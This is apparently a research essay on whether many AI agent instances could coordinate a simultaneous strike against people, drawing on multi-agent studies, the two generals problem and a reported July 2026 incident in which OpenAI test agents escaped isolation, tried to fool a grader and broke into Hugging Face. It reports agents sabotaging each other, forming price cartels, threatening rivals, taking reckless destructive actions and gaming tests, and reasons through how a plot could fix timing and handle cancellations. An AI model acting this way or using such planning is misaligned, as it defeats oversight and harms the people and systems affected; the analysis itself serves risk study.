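In one of the experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, 45 agents were all told to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual computer, and they shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which ones were new and valid. A team running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

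The comparison overstates the team's advantage. The team used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the separate agents used 6.5 million. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core directories, and about half of the team's findings were outside them. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found the same 12 flaws, but the team missed nine others that the separate agents found. Still, the team's agents chose for themselves where to search, built their own tools and came to specialise. Anthropic expects such teams to outdo uncoordinated search in future.

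Agents looking for flaws don't rely on each other's results, so one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Much larger teams can succeed at problems where one success is enough. Jha and colleagues mention that tens of thousands of agents worked on OpenAI's proof of a long-standing theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only effort, and one valid proof outweighs all the failures. A strike that needs most of its sites to succeed lacks this advantage.

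Anthropic also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game, which required the agents' code to work together. Agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. The larger the team, the smaller the share of changes that became part of the game. The 80-agent teams proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unresolved.

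Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but they did it by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that both shared files and completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste, so the games' quality is weak evidence about coordination. Anthropic also had no human teams for comparison.

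Working separately is often sensible, and human programmers do it too. A plan with a hundred separate sites might suit agents that work this way. But the sites would still share a date, a communication system and a secret, and a change to any of these would affect every instance.

### Facts that only one agent holds

In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, only one of four agents knew each decisive fact. Only groups of Mythos 5 usually chose the right option, although a single agent with all the facts almost always did. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so groups of the other models did worse after discussion than they would have by guessing. To succeed, an agent had to realise that a fact only it knew was decisive, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. Groups of people fail at the same two points, because members never mention what only they know or stop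 pressing it once the others seem to agree.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this kind of loss on 32 puzzles, using eleven models. One agent received the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. Then two copies of the same model received half the information each and could exchange up to 50 messages. The puzzles were easy for one agent, so the difference mostly reflects the cost of coordinating:

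collaboration tax = score of one agent with all the facts − score of two copies with half the facts each

The weakest models lost roughly half their score when they had to work in pairs. Across the whole range, more capable models lost less. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1, so working as a pair lowered their score by at most 0.07. All the models lost most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a route when each agent has half the map, because the two agents have to agree on where to start counting and in which direction.

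Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four habits: agents stated facts that neither had received, didn't ask their partner for what they lacked, answered without combining the two halves of the information, or accepted their partner's answer without working it out themselves. Instructions aimed at all four habits recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval roughly 24 to 52%). This suggests that much of the problem is poor communication, which is easier to fix than poor reasoning.

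Mixed pairs pose a difficulty for a planner that wants different models to back each other up. When GPT-5 was paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, it made up for a good deal of the difference between them, but not all of it. The pair scored between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with 0.93 for two copies of GPT-5 and 0.35 for two copies of GPT-4.1-nano.

Agents in larger groups do not necessarily correct each other better. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 debates in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer, on subjects from medicine to programming, with 500 that ended correctly. Of the debates that ended correctly, 91% still contained at least one error.

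| What went wrong during the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| An error of reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| The group agreed too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong view of the question persisted | 8% | 60% |
| The group failed to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both kinds of debate, but the groups responded to them differently. Problems often began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. If most agents started out wrong, the group recovered only about a third of the time. Agents who were right but in the minority lost the argument in 13.5% of all debates and won it in 5.8%.

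Pitre and colleagues found that going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed minorities that had the right answer. Letting agents look up evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on questions that required several facts. The study used older open models and short debates, so the rates probably overstate the problem for agents of late 2026. It also did not test agents coordinating work through files and tools, as they would in a long operation.

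In a strike, a warning from only one instance could be a problem for the attackers. That instance may have found that its site differs from what the plan assumes, or that people have become suspicious. The other instances see no sign of trouble and probably share the planner's assumptions, since copies tend to judge alike. If they treat the warning as a mistake, they may go ahead with a plan that one of them knows is wrong.

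### Do better models coordinate better?

The best-known earlier study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). They analysed more than 1,600 records from seven systems, which failed between 41% and 87% of the time, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026). Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% of these failures came from faulty specifications, such as unclear roles, 37% from agents misunderstanding or working against each other, and 21% from poor checking of results.

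Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare agent teams with human ones and warn that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. Their failure rates are out of date because they studied much weaker models than today's, but their conclusion is harder to dismiss.

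Later evidence suggests that capability helps models coordinate but doesn't guarantee that they will. The collaboration tax fell steadily as capability rose, and Mythos 5 did far better than other models in the hidden-profile test. However, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 models in long tasks, which found that models that did well alone did not necessarily coordinate well. In the game experiment, Mythos Preview avoided shared work that Sonnet 5 managed.

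Newer models might still be prone to tacit planning. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a test in which agents could message only their neighbours in a network, some agents chose a strategy at the start and followed it without telling anyone. Others agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including wrong assumptions about the network.

Copies of one model can sometimes coordinate without communicating because they make the same guess about what to do. This is less reliable when their contexts differ, and even less reliable between different models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tests agents that had no chance to agree on anything beforehand, reports a case in which agents coordinated poorly with others because they relied on an arbitrary convention.

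### The two generals

Some of the difficulty would remain even if every agent reasoned perfectly. Computer scientists illustrate it with the two generals problem. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses credit the problem to the computer scientist Jim Gray.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether it arrived, so A will not attack without a reply. General B receives the message and replies, but cannot tell whether the reply arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs a confirmation of the reply, A needs a confirmation of that,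 and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack, even if every one arrives. Suppose some exchange did guarantee it, and take the shortest one that does. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the other must attack whether or not that message arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The only remaining possibility is an exchange with no messages, which leaves the generals without a plan.

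The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level of knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack. They also prove that if messages can fail to arrive, the only facts that can become common knowledge are those that would have become so without any messages.

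A plot could avoid this by settling the date before its instances separate. If every instance starts with the date in its instructions and has a reliable clock, they don't need to exchange messages. Halpern and Moses make a similar point about a group with a shared clock. At five o'clock, it becomes common knowledge in the group that it is five o'clock, even if no message arrives. Real clocks differ slightly, so the instances couldn't act at exactly the same moment, but a strike would only need them to act within a short interval.

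### Calling it off

A cancellation is new information that has to be sent as a message, so the instances face the generals' problem again. They need a rule for what to do if they hear nothing. If they go ahead by default, a site that misses the cancellation strikes alone and reveals the plot. They could instead wait for a final confirmation, but then a site that misses it stays idle while the others act. An instance that receives a cancellation also cannot be certain that the rest have received it, and if they are going to strike anyway, it might do better to join them.

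Repeating messages makes this problem much less serious in practice. Halpern and Moses note that generals can make a joint attack highly probable, though not certain, if the chance of losing a message is low enough. Suppose a coordinator sends a cancellation to 100 sites, and each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost. Sending one message per site reaches all of them 37% of the time, and sending three per site reaches all of them 99.99% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single fault cuts some sites off completely, the chance of reaching every site cannot exceed 99%, however many copies the coordinator sends. The plotters would also be most likely to need a cancellation when something had gone wrong, and that could be a fault in their communications.

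For coordination, guaranteed delivery by a known deadline is more useful than speed. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. The first general prepares after sending the emissary, and the second prepares after receiving him. The plan works even though neither has an accurate clock and they learn the news at different times, because each can rely on the other to know it in time to prepare.

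By the same reasoning, a correction can come too late. If messages can take up to two hours and a site needs one hour to change its preparations, nobody can safely change the plan in the last three hours. Messages between computers usually take less than a second, but an agent also has to read them. In the system tested in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a message waits until the recipient's current turn ends. In Jha and colleagues' system, an agent is notified when a message arrives and chooses whether to open it. An instance in the middle of a long task might therefore miss a cancellation that reached its computer minutes earlier.

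A shared record that every instance consults before acting would reduce the need for messages. Halpern and Moses observe that if processors base all their knowledge on a common memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. Real instances would only approximate this, because each would still have to read the record at the right time and might lose access to it. Investigators who found the record would also uncover the whole plot.

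People face these problems too. Halpern and Moses show that, strictly speaking, people cannot gain common knowledge of a new fact either, but they can still coordinate because most joint action requires less. Armies have the same trouble recalling an attack, usually with slower communications and less accurate clocks. Agents probably have less of this friction than people, but they cannot eliminate it.

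### Can training remove the difficulty?

In most of the teams described so far, developers had given the models instructions about teamwork but had not necessarily trained them for it. Developers at the time often wrote out each agent's role and even how many helpers to start. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, predicted that developers would instead train models to make these choices, just as training had made it unnecessary to tell a model to "think step by step". The group thought hand-written roles would not last because teams would be so useful and computing power so plentiful.

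Jha and colleagues tested such training directly. They gave each of four copies of a very small model one private number, and the team had to produce a sorted list of all four numbers. Teams rewarded as a whole for a correct list succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams trained to imitate successful ones and 13% for teams in which each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer. In the last case, sending a number helped only the other agents, so more and more of them waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually sent nothing.

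With a team reward, by contrast, most teams learned to have each agent announce its number once, before reading anything. These teams had trained only in groups of four, but with eight agents they still succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitators. With sixteen agents, every method performed poorly. Even after training, some agents submitted a wrong answer despite having all the information, or trusted a report that nobody had checked.

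Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three agents to bid for the right to act, with no coordinator. On a Minecraft task, they scored 41.5 on average, while the best of three other ways of coordinating the same trained agents scored 25.4. Performance also fell less in larger groups when some members dropped out, which would help any operation that expects to lose instances. But only the highest bidder acts at each turn, so the agents learned to take turns rather than to act simultaneously.

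Both experiments used small models and simple tasks, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. For strong agents, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* calls proper coordination toward a common goal "an open question". Running three strong agents in parallel on machine-learning problems improved their best attempts, but the agents did not pick those attempts out, so their final submissions were about as good as before.

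If training does succeed on a larger scale, plotters would benefit without any effort, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to teach agents to share information and divide work. The need for secrecy might not hinder these skills much. Jha and colleagues rewarded teams for using fewer tokens, and their trained teams sent fewer messages than the less successful ones. But training cannot guarantee that messages arrive, so the instances would still need to agree beforehand on what to do when they hear nothing.

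## Would instances turn against one another?

Copies of one model will fight each other if their instructions conflict, but they may collude almost at once if they can all gain by it. Agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way through lost messages and wrong guesses, but they will turn against one another only if their goals are incompatible. A strike presupposes a common goal, so the risk of conflict depends on how copies of one model could come to have different goals.

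### How copies get different goals

Many of an instance's goals come from its context. If one user tells an instance to make a website as fast as possible, and another user tells a second instance to make it as cheap as possible, the two instances have incompatible jobs even though they have the same weights.

Even identical instructions can cause a conflict if they refer to whoever is reading them. Two copies told "finish your task first" have the same instruction, but only one can achieve it. Two copies told "get the website working" have no such conflict, because the result is the same whichever of them does the work. Instances in a plot can likewise share a victory if they all want AI systems in general to hold power, but not if each wants power for itself.

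Training might encourage the self-centred goals. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson says that if developers rewarded each agent in a team for its own contribution, agents could gain by free-riding, claiming credit for others' work, or hiding their own work so that no other agent could take it. When Jha and colleagues rewarded the small models individually, the models merely stopped sending their numbers to the rest of the team.

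Goals may also drift apart during a long run. An instance that has spent weeks protecting one part of a plan might come to treat that part as the whole point. Anderson suggests, more speculatively, that agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, and that ambitious goals spread most because agents that hold them need more help. A new goal splits the group only if it reaches some instances and not others. Anderson also argues that context-dependent goals can be highly correlated across copies, so whatever changes one copy's goal will often change the others'. Drift would therefore divide copies mainly where their contexts differ, as they would in a worldwide operation.

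Conflicts between instances differ somewhat from human rivalry because they usually come from the instances' assignments, and may end when those assignments change. People compete for pay, rank and safety, and they carry these interests from one job to the next. An instance has no salary or career, and its developer can copy it or give it other work at any time. It may still resist interruption, because it cannot finish its task if someone stops it.

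### Three instances and one server

Anthropic tested what happens when assignments conflict, after seeing something similar in real use. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. Each instance had its own virtual computer, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

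All the models quickly assumed that the other instances were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their software as another instance's. Some of the sabotage software could copy itself. The fight grew out of a false assumption, because each instance was only following its own, equally legitimate instructions.

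Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one instance locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one instance refused to go on.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the 120 Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. Anthropic thinks part of the difference is whether a model considers what the others are trying to do. The older models repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating.

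When instances made peace, they often left notes apologising, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The instance working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers then conceded and so abandoned what their users had asked for.

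The 98% figure overstates how peaceable Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with both Mythos models, one instance won by force before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic says that a model that is better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at cooperating, and can use force sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise reports that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. In some of these cases, measurements inside the model indicated that it was aware of overstepping.

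Even a quarrel that the plotting agents resolved could damage their plan. Two hours of fighting might do little harm during months of preparation, but it would ruin a strike that every site had to begin at the same time. People would also be likely to notice locked accounts and failing programs. The agents could not ask a human to settle the dispute, because the request would expose them.

Quarrels could also add up. If an operation produced fifty disputes like this one, each with an independent 98% chance of ending in a truce, the chance that all fifty would end that way is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The true figure could be higher because copies tend to act alike, so the failures might cluster. The instances in a plot would also have much less to fight about than these three did.

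### Separate agents for separate people

Most conflicts of interest are less stark than a conflict over which of three languages to use for one program. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied requests that competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, comparing teams of agents that each served one user against a single agent that served everyone.

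The scenarios were set in four environments. In the first, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers wanted their corrections included in a software release before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so each new booking displaced a routine one. In the fourth, groups shared a food order or a trip, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The table gives results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order, with teams whose agents could message each other.

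| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | What helped the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
| Software release (share of the best possible value) | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | Firm instructions to book a visit the same day |
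| Group order or trip (request honoured) | About twice the teams' rate | About half the single agent's rate | No ordering until the agent has read its messages |

Much of this loss occurred without hostility. In the computing environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67% of cases was it in that agent's context when it placed the order.

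Some agents did interfere with others' work, and how often they did so varied greatly by model. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because stopping a minor job left more of the budget for an important one. In the group orders, at least one agent changed the order against the user's request in 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these changes caused the teams' poor results. They also relied on a Claude model to judge whether an agent had obtained consent, without checking its judgements against people's.

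The remedies worked when they suited the problem. A Claude team under a leader told to rank jobs by value did better than a single agent when four or eight users shared a computing budget, but not when sixteen did. In the clinic, three added instructions raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. But appointing one agent to place the group order barely helped. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 47% came out right with a leader and 46% with no change. Making the agent read its messages first raised the share to 73%.

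A planner that had written every instance's instructions could easily use all these remedies. It could rank the tasks before anyone started, name a leader, and stop instances from acting on a shared resource while they had unread messages. It would first have to find out which remedy its problem needed, though, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody can count on having a leader in systems that arise on their own. So this kind of friction should hinder a centrally planned strike less than one that grew out of many agents' separate jobs.

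### When copies collude instead

Anthropic's pricing game shows how little it can take for copies to cooperate. Between three and eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and in its simplest form the sellers undercut each other until the price falls to what they paid.

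Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item and charge 15, and thirty customers buy one each, always from the cheapest seller. The sellers split the customers and make 50 each per round. If one of them drops its price to 14.90, it gets all thirty customers and makes 147 that round. If the others then cut their prices to 10 permanently, it makes nothing afterwards. Colluding earns each seller 150 over three rounds, so undercutting is worthwhile only for a seller that expects the game to last fewer than three rounds.

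When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They still colluded without the channel, because they could follow each other's prices on the public board. These agents had selfish goals but cooperated because a price war would have hurt them all. The three instances on the server could not all gain so easily, since only one language could win.

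Being alike does not guarantee that agents will cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the others, but everyone does worse if all betray than if all cooperate. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A copy that expected the others to choose as it did would have had good reason to cooperate, but evidently these agents either did not reason that way or did not act on it.

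Developers can change these tendencies, sometimes by accident. Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced training to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to that training and to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. The training had apparently made Claude more willing both to conspire with competitors and to threaten them.

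### What could still divide a plot

The server experiment is weak evidence about a strike, because Anthropic wrote the instructions to conflict and did not tell the instances about each other. Instances plotting a strike would know about each other and are assumed to want the same thing. If that assumption holds, and they do not care which of them achieves the goal, they would have less to quarrel over than almost any human conspiracy, and would not have rival commanders as the Prussian army did in 1806.

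If each instance wanted control for itself, deciding which one got it would be a serious problem. Suppose ten such instances plan a strike with a 60% chance of success, after which each is equally likely to end up in control. Each then has a 6% chance of control. Now suppose one of them holds back some of its resources for the struggle afterwards. The strike's chance of success falls to 54%, but that instance's chance of winning the struggle after a successful strike doubles to 20%, so its overall chance of control rises to 10.8%. If all ten hold back, none gains an advantage. If the strike's chance of success then falls to 10%, each has only a 1% chance of control.

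Human coalitions face the same temptation. Copies might escape it by recognising that they will probably all make the same decision, though the agents in the prisoner's dilemma did not manage this. It is also unknown whether a model that turned against people would seek power for itself or pursue some result regardless of who achieved it.

New models could also divide a plot. Developers now replace their models every few months, much faster than armies usually replace all their officers, so a plot that took a year to prepare might well outlast the model that began it. A successor has different weights and training, and may not share the older model's aim. If the plotters told it about the plan, it might report them. If they didn't, a more capable system unaware of the plan would be working in the same places, perhaps doing the jobs their own instances used to do.

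Agents from rival developers would have even less in common. Plotters might want them as backups that fail on different occasions, or might find them already running at some of the sites. Without a shared aim, the two sides would need a bargain, and the pricing game suggests that agents can reach one quickly. But the agents in that game could see each other's prices every round and punish cheating in the next. A promise to share power after a strike would be much harder to enforce, because the side that comes out stronger may never need the other again. Either side might also do better by warning people before the strike.

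Anderson argues that the model monitoring a group of agents should always be different from the one the agents run on, and ideally from a different family, because whatever turns one copy of a model against its developers may turn the other copies too. He notes that developers usually use a different model as the monitor, but seldom one from a different family.

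## What did the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents show?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves within days, without human direction, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They showed little of the self-interest and disloyalty that hamper human groups. But they spent most of their effort on a shared mistake, often interfered with each other's work, and lost all the known leaders of the attack in one night.

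### What happened

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can attack a given program through a given weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a secret piece of data from inside the program. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not lead to the secret. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep each one isolated. Some agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another.

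About 1,200 agents used the main message board. In less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR and Redwood Research, and around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

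OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period than the outside investigation did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message asking other agents for help |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents crashes a software service that they share |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI repairs and rebuilds the service, which also wipes the agents' messages |
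| 8 July | Agents in the restarted tests begin exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and then to their part in the attack |

The outside investigators looked at events up to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published. On their first two visits, they had records of only about 30% of the relevant activity. They worked out how the agents' projects fitted together after OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of records. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. They could not run the research model, and they used AI agents for most of the reading and sometimes missed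 those agents' errors.

### Days of work on a check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message on the board, an agent proposed a way to work out the secret for any task without attacking the program. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that another agent had confirmed within four hours that the method worked. Any agent that submitted a secret found this way would have passed.

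But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check where a grader inspects the record of each run to see whether the agent used the intended weakness. OpenAI had left this check out of its own version. The agents assumed it was there and concluded that their answer was useless by itself. They also thought that merely seeing the answer would make an agent fail. They called agents that had seen it "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

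So they began several large projects to fool the grader they imagined. METR believes these projects took up most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of them. The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would provide this but hoped to find something useful. OpenAI concluded that none of this work improved the agents' scores.

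The mistake lasted because the agents could hardly test it. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that submitted the simple answer and passed could not tell the others. Some agents tried to arrange for information about the grader to reach the board after their runs ended. By 11 July they had learned part of the command that started the grader, but not what the grader checked. Having hundreds of agents didn't help, since they relied on the same paper and read it the same way. A human team could have made this mistake too, because the paper described the test correctly and only OpenAI's version differed.

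The agents corrected some other mistakes much faster. Their virtual computers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, and the agents wanted to predict when. Early on, some blamed a lack of memory, until agents reported crashes where memory was plentiful. One agent then claimed, on very little evidence, that the crashes came at regular intervals. Its forecast failed, and others soon rejected it. Around 11 July, a different agent made the same kind of forecast from the gap between two waves of crashes and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. The agents could see within hours that a forecast like this was wrong, but they never saw anything that contradicted their belief about the grader.

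### Duplicated work, accidents and broken rules

Even the main message board was a duplicate. The agent that founded it didn't know that other agents had started one about five hours earlier. Agents also invented personal mailboxes twice. The first mailbox, created on 9 July, never received a message. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the common list of messages had become too long to use, and this time the practice spread.

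One agent became a coordinator, largely to deal with what it called "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

Some agents put themselves out of action by experimenting on the machines they ran on, where an error could end their own run. One volunteered to try to force a crash and promised to report back, but its record ends right after the experiment. Within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it. On the evening of 9 July, an agent called off a different experiment after all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped in the five minutes before its warning, more than in any other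 five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

A crash could also return an agent's memory to an earlier point while leaving its messages on the board. METR estimates that crashes erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Human organisations seldom have members who forget their most recent work without knowing it.

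Copies were also easy to mistake for each other. Early on 13 July, one agent mixed up two names, posted as somebody else and set off an action by accident. Within about half an hour, agents had begun signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers verify who wrote them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

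The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They used HOLD to tell others to wait or leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and GO to approve one. These rules worked rather well in one case, when a file that a team needed had disappeared and the only agent allowed to replace it was not answering. A teammate that had a copy looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The absent agent later returned and thanked it.

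In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Nobody did, so it went ahead. The agent faced the same difficulty as the two generals, because silence can mean that everyone agrees or that nobody has read the message. A third agent discovered that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD, so the wrong program was about to run. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that ignored requests to pause and blocked a queue others were waiting to use. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes. Neither investigation published a count of violations, so it is hard to say whether a human group of this size would have been more orderly.

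### The night the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, at the height of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. Most of them came from two batches that OpenAI had started at different times. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the attack's eleven most important coordinators, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. The agents hadn't discussed any approaching limit on their runs, so the investigators think some outside process shut them down. They don't know what that process was.

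This was a common failure like the one in the earlier example of a hundred sites, except that the fault probably lay outside the agents. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, but by 13 July one of the remaining agents was directing much of the work still under way, including a renewed effort against OpenAI's own systems.

When Hugging Face shut them out that day, the agents still had no general way of getting past the grader they believed in. But METR thinks they had reached several intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, probably could not have. The investigators also found it hard to tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them from their tasks.

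A later group may have come closer. One of the agents' projects was to replace the impossible programs in their tests with versions they could solve. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt that began on 9 July and finds no evidence that any replacement ran. But Cotra reads the report's timeline as showing that agents using a newer model succeeded on 19 July.

### What human friction was missing?

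METR noticed no free-riding, where an agent takes what the board offers and works only on its own task. A few agents did concentrate on their own tasks, but most shared what they found, usually without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades of favours made up a very small part of the traffic. The small models that Jha and colleagues rewarded individually had been much less generous.

Some agents even risked failing their own tests to help the others. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and can run an experiment that would certainly make it fail but would raise 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, but one that counts everyone's score equally should volunteer, because the group gains three expected passes (300 × 1%) and loses 0.05.

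Several agents reasoned roughly this way. One hesitated because it had plenty of its budget left (the amount of work it could still do before its run ended). Others pressed it, and it decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That remark also suggests why these sacrifices may have been smaller than they look, and much smaller than those of soldiers who would otherwise expect to survive. Many of the volunteers believed they were poisoned and would fail whatever they did, and recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out.

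Some agents also hesitated or backed out. The agent that first suggested gathering information from the grader planned to try a more ambitious version at the end of its own run. It removed this experiment minutes before submitting, because it put the risk of spoiling its submission at more than 10% and decided that the group would learn too little to justify that risk. Another agent promised to take part in a different test, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A recruiter told it to honour its commitment, and it seems to have given in.

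The agents handed over work quickly. About ten hours after the founder of the board posted its first message, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder saw that the newcomer could take the research further and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer became the coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments. A human leader might have held on to the position or taken weeks to brief a successor. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. So a change of model doesn't necessarily stop the work, at least when the new agents have the same goal as the old ones.

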